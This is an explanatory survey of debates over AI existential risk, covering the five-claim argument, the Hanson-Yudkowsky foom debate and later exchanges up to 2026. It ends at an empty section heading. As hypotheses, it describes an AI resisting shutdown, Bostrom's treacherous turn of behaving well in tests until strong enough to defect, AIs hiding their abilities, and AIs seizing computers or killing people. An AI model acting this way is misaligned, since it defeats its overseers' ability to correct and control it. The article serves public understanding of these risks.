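# Public and academic debates over whether AI poses an existential risk

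## What the debates are about

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since 2006, scientists, philosophers, economists, executives and writers have argued in public over whether the risk is real and how likely it is. Some expect AI to kill everyone, while others think the idea is science fiction.

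Under the second half of the definition, an existential catastrophe need not kill anybody. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, follows fellow philosopher Toby Ord in counting any event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. Permanent rule by AI systems over a living, even comfortable, humanity could meet that test. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, count extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a world where AI systems hold political control but still allow people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. People who expect the same future can therefore disagree about whether it is a catastrophe.

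### Where the argument came from

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In a 1959 lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, reasoned that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought it would end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

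Good gave the argument its standard form in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". A machine that far surpassed any human being at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) ends its quotation of the passage there. Good's full sentence, which appears in an extract from Nick Bostrom's book on Bookmate, adds the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, a forecast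 that the website SuperintelligenceRecord now lists as a miss.

The 1965 passage leaves open what the machine would do with its abilities. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro took up that question in *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper arguing that a harmless goal does not make an AI system harmless. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, combined the two lines of thought in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a premise-by-premise reconstruction on a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology website, the book's central thesis is that an explosion in machine intelligence is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of it.

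### The five claims

Writers have since divided the argument differently. Carlsmith uses six premises, while Cappelen and colleagues use two. Most public debates are about one or more of five claims.

1. Ability: AI can come to exceed humans at nearly everything. Example: one system outperforms the best chemists, the best hackers and the best negotiators.
2. Speed: the passage to such AI may be too fast for people to react. Example: an AI system redesigns itself several times in the months that a parliament needs to pass one law.
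3. Goals: intelligence does not bring good goals with it. Example: a brilliant machine cares only about how many paperclips exist.
4. Power-seeking: most goals give reasons to seek power. Example: a chess robot stops people from unplugging it, since an unplugged robot wins no games.
5. Failure to correct: people may fail to notice or correct the problem in time. Example: an AI system behaves well in every test because good behaviour gets it released.

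### Ability and speed

The AI in claim 1 is usually called a superintelligence, meaning that it far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The argument that one could exist starts from the limits of the brain. Carlsmith points out that neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second and the brain has to fit inside a skull, whereas a computer chip runs millions of times faster and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These differences make it unlikely that human ability is the upper limit on intelligence, though they don't show how to build a superintelligence.

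One objection is that intelligence is a collection of different abilities, such as learning, reasoning and creativity, and may not be a single quantity that a machine could have more of. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the danger does not depend on intelligence being a single quantity, because millions of roughly human-level systems in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons could also threaten humanity. Carlsmith's argument likewise requires only systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion.

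Part of claim 1 had come true by late 2026. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate, compared with about one hour in March 2025. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem from 1991. But the models' abilities were uneven. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google found that the five best models averaged 86% on questions that are easy for people when a model had to answer a question correctly every time to get credit.

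Claim 2 rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. "Intelligence explosion" now means a very fast rise in ability that comes from this loop. "Takeoff" is the transition, fast or slow, from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. "Foom" is slang for the most sudden kind of takeoff. In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or harder.

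Some people who worry about AI don't base their case on a fast takeoff. Carlsmith gives speed less weight than earlier writers did, arguing that a gradual takeoff can also go wrong if competing companies and governments use the extra time badly. Yudkowsky thinks a fast takeoff is likely, but notes that whether it was good or bad would depend entirely on the AI's goals.

### Goals and power

Aligning an AI means making its goals and behaviour match what people intend. The reason to think this will not happen by itself is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any end, so a very intelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay or calculate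 digits of pi. An old objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is right and act on it. Bostrom answers that even if moral truths exist and motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

The thesis concerns what is possible, not which goals AI systems will in fact have, and Carlsmith allows that intelligence and good goals could still tend to occur together in practice. To get from possibility to danger, the argument needs evidence that training produces goals nobody intended. David Thorstad (2026) describes one small example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, in which designers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head.

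Thorstad doubts that such cases scale up. He points out that a system that slightly overvalues green tea is also misaligned, but is no cause for worry. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The exchange is good evidence against the idea of a machine that follows instructions absurdly literally, but weaker evidence about what a much more capable system would do, because a system can represent human morality accurately without acting on it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess, which would not start trying to win if it were made cleverer and taught what people mean by "good".

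Claim 4 is the thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals will have the same sub-goals. Omohundro explained it with a chess robot in a short conference talk of March 2008, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk*. The robot's only aim is to win games. It can't win if someone switches it off, so by its own standard it should prevent that. More computing power would help it win, so it should get more, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts on the way. Omohundro expected it to "behave like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot would do this without hatred, and the Singularity Institute, the earlier name of Yudkowsky's research organisation, attributed the danger to indifference and competition for scarce resources.

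Bostrom's list of shared sub-goals includes survival, protecting one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an agent seeks. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. But public debate often omits Bostrom's qualification that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it lacks easy ways of gaining resources or faces rivals as strong as itself.

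Thorstad objects that claim 4 confuses what would help an agent with what the agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for existential risk requires AI systems to seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that neither informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems on power-seeking establish that they would. But his example depends on his having these other concerns. A defender will answer that, according to claim 3, a machine might not have them, so claims 3 and 4 depend on each other more than a list of five separate claims suggests.

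### Noticing and correcting

People normally learn to handle a technology by watching it fail. *Superintelligence* contains a story, reproduced in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, about why that might not work for AI. In the story, driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they become smarter, and everybody concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. A research group then tests a far more general system in a closed environment, finds it cooperative, and releases it. The system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is too strong for anyone to resist, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. If Bostrom is right, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of good goals, and a critic who cites such behaviour will not persuade a defender of his argument.

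Carlsmith gives more attention to reasons for hope. He expects failures of growing severity, such as AI systems that steal money or seize infrastructure, and he thinks people may well contain them and respond with recalls, laws and treaties. Societies have held back from technologies before, such as human cloning. Correction could still fail if AI abilities improve too quickly, if safer systems cost more and lose out in competition, or if a misaligned system keeps behaving well long after its release because open defiance is still too risky.

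### Breaking one link

Taken together, the claims form a chain. A critic needs to break only one link, and *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a forum post, is a catalogue of positions each of which would, if true, dispose of the whole worry. A defender need not prove any link, and has only to show that the whole chain is not improbable. Carlsmith's own figures show how this works. For the period up to 2070 he gave the following probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier steps hold:

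| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building powerful, planning AI systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% |
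| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith gives each step a probability of at least 40%, but the product is about 5%. A critic who halves one of these probabilities lowers the total to about 2.5%, which many people would still consider an alarming risk to humanity. Carlsmith warns that the method has biases. People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the estimate. Catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps.

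Cappelen and colleagues shift the burden of proof to the sceptic. They list four ways humanity might survive: science stalls, the world bans the research, powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Any one of these would be enough, but each has its difficulties, and the sceptic has to say which will hold and why. If each has an even chance of holding when the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 1 in 16. The logic is the same as before, but now the sceptic's account looks speculative.

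Some positions fall outside the chain. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the usual picture of an AI takeover with an "accumulative" one, in which lesser harms from AI slowly weaken economic and political structures until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. Refuting claim 4 would not refute the accumulative picture. On the other side of the debate, *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how speakers on AI risk reason, includes five who argue that superintelligent AI would help humanity survive nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. These speakers can accept that AI brings some risk and still want to build it.

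### Probabilities and cruxes

A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. It is best understood as a betting probability. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% would consider odds of nine to one against catastrophe fair in a hypothetical bet. It is not a measurement, because there is no record of how many civilisations have built superintelligence and survived. The AI scientist Yann LeCun has put the figure below 0.01% and Yudkowsky puts it above 95%, and no existing measurement could show either figure to be wrong.

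The numbers are also less comparable than they look, because Carlsmith's 5% covered one kind of catastrophe before 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider several kinds over a few thousand years. Carlsmith found that low and high guesses for the steps in his argument moved the total between about 1% and 40%, and that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 it was above 10%. He wanted the figures to make disagreement more productive.

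A crux is more useful for that purpose than an overall probability. A crux is a point on which a person would change their overall view if they changed their mind about it. Carlsmith says he would be far less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that any one of his six premises was false, so each is a crux for him. If two people with opposite conclusions share a crux, evidence on that point could bring them closer to agreement. Otherwise, each can win every argument on a favourite topic without changing the other's overall view.

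The same questions therefore apply to every debate from 2006 to 2026, whether on a blog, on a stage or in an academic journal: what each side argued, what the exchange clarified, what remained unresolved, and who, if anyone, changed position.

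## The foom debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Speed was the first of the five claims to get a long public debate. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky, who both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, argued over whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that one project would overpower the rest of the world. They debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the 55 posts of the original exchange, including guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller, and a transcript of the 2011 debate.

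Hanson disputed the idea of a "local explosion", as he called it in a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias. In this scenario, one machine, built by a project with a tiny share of the world's resources, goes within weeks from usually losing to a single person with ordinary tools to taking over the world. He did not dispute that machines would come to do nearly all mental tasks better than people, or that they could greatly speed up economic growth. If a local explosion can happen, one machine's goals may determine everyone's future, and its makers get a single attempt at aligning it. If it can't, there will be many AI systems with many owners, and people will have more time to notice problems.

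### The company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened the debate on 12 November 2008 with an imaginary company, UberTool. Some tools help people make better tools, and sometimes a group of tools improves together in a burst. UberTool plans to push its own tools through such a burst in secret, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that no more than three such bursts in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

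The closest real case Hanson knew of a small team trying to improve its own tools was that of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why a small team of AI minds should succeed where Engelbart had failed.

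Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did not change the inventors' brains. Better text editing helps a researcher a little, he argued, but the hard part of research is thinking, which the mouse did not improve. He also asked how Engelbart's tools differed from the two earlier things that had taken over the world, the first self-copying molecules and the human brain.

### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky's argument starts with optimisation power, the ability to steer events towards outcomes that are rare among all the possible ones. He measured it in bits. A process that reliably reaches the best 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes has ten bits of optimisation power, because 1,024 is two to the power of ten. Natural selection has some optimisation power even though it doesn't plan, and brains have more because they search far faster. Yudkowsky argued that the optimising process itself has rarely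 changed in the history of life. Natural selection kept the same basic method for billions of years. Farming, writing and science gave people better knowledge, but nobody could use it to build a better brain.

Yudkowsky compared humans with chimpanzees to argue that a small change in design can achieve a great deal. In his post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he noted that the two species share 95% of their genetic material and diverged only a few million years ago. He guessed that one improvement had led to another, as when the ability to model other minds helped our ancestors to model their own. He thought that AI need not advance in even steps either, and that a modest change might separate a system with a few clever tricks from one that can do science.

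In *Hard Takeoff*, another of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky expected a sudden break once an AI understood how to do AI theory as human researchers do. After that, every gain in ability would make the AI better at finding the next one. He thought people confused this feedback with ordinary progress, and in *Sustained Strong Recursion* he gave the example of a friend who buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest, pleased to have extra income forever. If the friend reinvested each payment at the same rate, he would have about $115,000 after fifty years.

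In the last step of the argument, one project pulls ahead. Suppose two projects are a month apart. If ability doubles every month, the leader is twice as able as its rival. If it doubles every day, the leader is about a billion times as able. A fast enough self-improvement loop could therefore turn an ordinary lead into a decisive one. Yudkowsky added that an AI could take over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs, which would make it harder for a rival to catch up.

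### Hanson's case

Hanson based his argument on economic history, which he saw as a few long periods of steady growth separated by short transitions. By his 2008 estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. The move to farming made growth about 280 times faster, and the move to industry made it a further 60 times faster. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, so Hanson, like Yudkowsky, was describing a future of very rapid change.

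Hanson argued that history contained no recent transition in which one small group took everything. Our form of life seems to have wiped out all trace of any others, but the gains from farming and industry spread much more widely, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. On 16 November 2008 he listed factors that decide how far the winner of a technological race outstrips the others. The winner's margin grows if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It shrinks if competitors can copy each other, share standards or need each other's products. By this reasoning, a successful AI company would buy from suppliers who share in its gains, and its rivals would imitate whatever worked.

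Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list but wanted to add one he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood it, and did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools. This was the centre of their disagreement, and they had reached it within four days.

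Hanson also differed from Yudkowsky in thinking that most of a mind's ability comes from the many particular things it knows, and less from a clever general design. He believed humans outdid chimpanzees largely because they could copy what others had learned. He praised Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand since 1984. He expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, or software copies of scanned human brains, which would compete with each other for work in an ordinary but very fast economy.

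A disagreement over method underlay the debate. Hanson wanted to rely on concepts that researchers had already tested on past events. Yudkowsky replied that a trend holds only as long as whatever produces it stays the same, and a machine that redesigns itself changes what produces the trend. In a passage that appears in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Debate, Again*, he also complained that there are endless possible analogies and everybody has a different one. Hanson's was the farming and industrial revolutions, but Yudkowsky's own argument also relies heavily on an analogy, to chimpanzees.

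### Jane Street, 2011

The motion at Jane Street was narrower than "foom". It held that the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly dominate a much larger fraction of the world than the pioneers of farming or industry had. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. According to Hanson's account, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson gave the result little weight because he thought contrarians usually gain votes in such debates. The total also fell by 20 votes, so the count does not show how many people either man persuaded.

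Hanson thought the crux was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general were. If there were a few huge ones, a team that found the first could use it to find the others before anyone else did, but no team could find more than a fraction of a great many small ones alone. This is hard to settle because nobody knows how to count undiscovered insights.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

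Yudkowsky tried to make the question more precise in his 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster chips or better algorithms, which let it think more. Yudkowsky called the gains from this process "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and argued that the dispute was about how large those returns are.

A simple model shows why the size of each gain relative to the last matters so much. Suppose the first round of improvement gives a gain of 1, and each later round gives r times the gain of the round before. The total gain is S = 1 + r + r² + r³ + …. The terms after the first add up to rS, so S = 1 + rS. If r is below 1, then S = 1/(1 − r).

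| r | Total gain after 50 rounds | Total gain in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 39.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | no limit |
| 1.1 | about 1,164 | no limit |

An AI can therefore improve itself, and use each improvement to find the next, without causing an intelligence explosion. At r = 0.5, each gain is half the last, so the total never exceeds twice the first gain. Early on, it is also hard to tell whether growth will level off. After ten rounds, the total is 9.6 times the first gain for r = 0.99 and 10 times for r = 1, but only the second total can grow without limit. In reality, r would also change over time, since the easy improvements run out and better researchers may find new ones.

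The model leaves out how long a round takes. Yudkowsky's comparison with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, helps show why that matters. Each neutron in the pile led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed. Without the delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same 1.0006. Similarly, an AI that can rewrite its own software, or buy or steal the use of existing computers, could complete its rounds much faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories.

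Yudkowsky described three possible worlds. In the "fizzle", problems get harder so fast that a machine needs exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance. A million units of work might yield six units of improvement, and reinvesting those six would add almost nothing. Even millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one. In the "combustion", returns stay slightly above break-even, as they have for the world economy, and AI raises growth gradually because no single system contributes more than a small share of all research. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. In the "explosion", an AI improves its own software, designs proteins, orders them by email from commercial laboratories and uses them to build molecular factories.

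Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting an intelligence explosion came from evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so bigger gains in intelligence did not seem to need exponentially more effort. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence concerns natural selection acting on brains, and the relationship between effort and gains may be different for engineers improving software.

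The fizzle has become harder to believe. In September 2026, OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents working for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. In *Noam Brown*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimated that this was as much thinking as one person could do in 4,000 years of full-time work. Brown, the OpenAI researcher he was interviewing, said that many agents are less efficient than one but can finish far sooner. However, this is a single problem in a field where a machine can check the answers, and it does not give a value for r in AI research.

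### Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021

The gradualist side later found a new advocate in Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI. He and Yudkowsky argued through blog posts and hours of online chat in late 2021, and the blogger Scott Alexander summarised the exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano still defended a testable prediction from his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output was then doubling about every 25 years, or growing roughly 3% a year. A four-year doubling would mean growth of 19% a year, which would be obvious.

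Paul Christiano reasoned that anyone who can build an impressive machine this year could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, and that slightly worse machines are still worth a lot of money. He argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it, so people would get a warning and could test weaker systems. Still, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

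Yudkowsky argued that even if AI abilities grow smoothly, economic figures may not show it. Regulators can delay self-driving cars for years, but an AI that intends harm would not wait for their approval. A deceptive AI might also hide its abilities until it is strong enough to win. He also denied that abilities must grow smoothly, citing the atomic bomb, which had no slightly worse predecessor, and the Wright brothers, who did not succeed by enlarging an earlier aeroplane that had failed to fly.

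The argument then turned to chimpanzees. Christiano argued that natural selection was not selecting for engineering ability. Apes gained little from being slightly better at science, so large improvements remained available until evolution reached them by chance. AI companies, by contrast, earn money from usefulness and look for every improvement they can find. Alexander compared evolution to a company that forgets to have a sales department. Its sales jump when it finally sets one up, but few real companies make that mistake. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point and turned back to his 2013 report. The exchange persuaded Alexander to put less weight on the chimpanzee argument.

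Christiano and Yudkowsky also estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but this is only mild evidence for his broader view, because his probability was about twice Christiano's.

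### Hanson's later views

Hanson kept his position as AI improved. In October 2017 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo Zero had learned Go from the rules alone. After three days of playing against itself, it beat an earlier champion version 100 games to 0. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that a simple general method can quickly overtake centuries of human knowledge. Hanson answered that Go is one narrow game, and that a program for it is weak evidence about how much a general mind needs to know. The AI researcher François Chollet and the writer Kevin Kelly raised other objections to an intelligence explosion that year.

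In 2019 Hanson used citations to measure how lumpy progress is. In every field, a few papers get a large share of the citations, and he argued that machine learning research is not unusual in this. If AI research is no lumpier than other research, one team is unlikely to find an insight that leaves everybody else behind. However, a field's past citations can look ordinary right up to the discovery that Yudkowsky worries about.

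In March 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject popular, Hanson set out what the foom story has to assume. The story assumes that an AI finds a way to improve itself that is far faster than any earlier method, works on a very wide range of tasks, and keeps working through many orders of magnitude of improvement. It also assumes that the system becomes an agent with its own goals, that these goals change radically as it grows, and that its owners notice nothing until too late, even with other AIs helping them monitor it. Hanson thought this combination very unlikely. A defender would reply that the assumptions are not independent, because a capable enough system would be good at hiding its plans.

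In July 2024 Hanson debated Liron Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, who largely shares Yudkowsky's view. Shapira put his p(doom) at about 50%, and Hanson put his below 1%. Shapira argued that there is a general ability to bring about chosen outcomes and that humans are far from its upper limit. Hanson relied on long-run economic trends and on his old view that human power comes from shared culture. His position on the central point had not changed since the blog exchange sixteen years earlier.

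### Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2026

The best-known story of a fast takeoff is now *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with Alexander and three others in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026 the company's algorithms improve one and a half times as fast as they would without AI help. In January 2027 they improve three times as fast, and by that autumn the AIs doing the research make a year of progress in a week. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing China, and its misaligned AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems it can understand, but a small committee ends up with enormous power.

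Jane Street returned to the question in 2026. In September, Patel shared an announcement of a panel planned for October in San Francisco, with Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil, Ryan Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla as panelists and Ron Minsky as host. Kokotajlo and Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the question on Patel's podcast on 27 November.

Patel expected a debate and was surprised by how much the researchers agreed. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he said they differed mainly on how likely it was that an intelligence explosion before 2029 would make AIs more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Patel's summary gave Erdil's estimate as around 20%, while Erdil himself said 10–20%.

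Erdil's reason was that he doubted the "software-only singularity", in which a company's chips and supply of real-world data stay fixed, but better AIs use the same chips more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better AIs. For an explosion, this loop has to continue through many orders of magnitude and deliver something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil did not think the evidence justified much confidence in that. In the terms of the 2013 report, he doubted that returns would stay high enough for long enough without new hardware.

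Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. Progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and weaknesses such as AI systems' need for huge amounts of data to learn would soon disappear. When Patel suggested that he expected everyone to be dead within a few years, Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people would probably lose control to misaligned AIs in a couple of years unless the companies slowed down substantially.

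They also differed over how AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink humans would treat humans, and over how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. This is a dispute about claim 3, and a slower takeoff would not settle it. Erdil thought it was too early to pause, but both wanted a serious plan and thought the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need China's agreement to a treaty.

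Their forecasts for 2027 were easier to check. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence, while Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expected AIs that could beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Erdil was the sceptic in this conversation, but his estimate of 10–20% within three years is far above anything Hanson had allowed.

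### The record so far

Yudkowsky told Christiano in 2021 that events had matched his own views better than Hanson's. He has a good case on the nature of the machines. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the strongest AI systems came from general learning methods and large amounts of computing power, not from facts typed in by hand. Hanson can answer that these systems had to absorb a vast quantity of human writing, which fits his view that a mind's power comes from what it knows.

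Hanson has been closer to right about who builds leading models. Training one takes expensive data centres, and no small project has come close to building one. In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were releasing models of broadly similar strength, and Chinese developers who let anyone download their models were some months behind. Ideas leak and rivals copy them, as Hanson expected. But this evidence comes from the period before AI does most of the research, and Yudkowsky's prediction is about what happens afterwards.

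Evidence on that began to arrive in autumn 2026, and it is mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate.

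In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its research from AI, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited the unusually strong results of one Gemini 4 model to more computing power and investment. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November, when he called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both accounts come from the company itself, and neither shows how much AI has sped up its research.

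An explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising, and a single doubling could happen with r well below 1. A company that makes two years of progress each year gains one year annually on a rival moving at the normal pace. *AI 2027* gave a multiple of one and a half for early 2026 and three for January 2027, so a doubling falls between them, although the measures are not the same. Hanson's and Yudkowsky's scenarios differ on whether the next doubling of the pace would take less time than the last, and whether the company that achieves it would pull away from the others.

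Several people changed their forecasts without waiting for that. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that METR's findings prompted many to reconsider and that Kokotajlo's group published an update. Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but that he now expected AIs to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) instead grew more doubtful that people should be arguing about this at all.

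Christiano's forecast is the most striking, given the side he took in 2021. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that, if AI development did not slow down, superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. If that happens, world output will probably not have had time to double over four years first, so the test he proposed in 2018 would favor Yudkowsky. He wanted the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft.

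## Summit panels, a philosophy symposium and the Edge essays, 2006–2015

Between 2006 and 2015, Yudkowsky's institute, a scientific society, a philosophy journal and a website invited scientists and philosophers to discuss, on stage or in print, the same questions that Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about on a blog. Many of the guests had no stake in the idea of an intelligence explosion, and some thought the subject was silly.

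### The Singularity Summits

The Singularity Institute held the first Singularity Summit with a Stanford University programme on 13 May 2006, with free entry, and the series ran until 2012. The institute's press release, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006), advertised a day on the creation of superintelligence and its consequences. Most of the speakers listed in Upcoming's *Singularity Summit at Stanford* took the idea seriously, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave the keynote. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* had popularised the word "singularity". The list also included Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

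The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) notes in *The Singularity* that Hofstadter had organised meetings on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. Hofstadter's objection in these years was mainly to the dates. According to Chalmers, he doubted in a 2005 text that anyone could predict AI from trends in computer hardware, and was sceptical of forecasts measured in decades. Faster chips do not show people what program to run on them. In a 2008 interview quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, he said that he preferred a world where computers are "still very very stupid", and that Kurzweil's future would certainly mean the end of human life. He was therefore sceptical of claim 2, speed, but already shared much of the fear. In 2023 he gave up his view of the timing.

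Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, raised a different doubt at the 2007 Summit. According to Reason magazine (2007), he said that world output had grown by a steady 1.6% a year for a century, and that life expectancy showed no sign of acceleration either. (The figure fits output per person better than total output, which grew faster.) Kurzweil answered that his claim was mainly about information technology, and that output figures miss improvements in quality. An Apple II computer cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 money, while a far more capable iMac cost $1,149.

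Norvig and Kurzweil answered each other, but only about one meaning of "singularity". In 2007 Yudkowsky distinguished three: Kurzweil's accelerating change across technology, the novelist Vernor Vinge's horizon beyond which nobody can predict events, and Good's intelligence explosion. Norvig's growth figures are evidence against Kurzweil's version but have little bearing on Good's, in which the economy could behave normally until machines are good at designing machines. Separating these meanings was the most useful result of the early Summits, because a critic of "the singularity" could easily refute one and believe he had refuted them all.

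### The AAAI panel, 2008–2009

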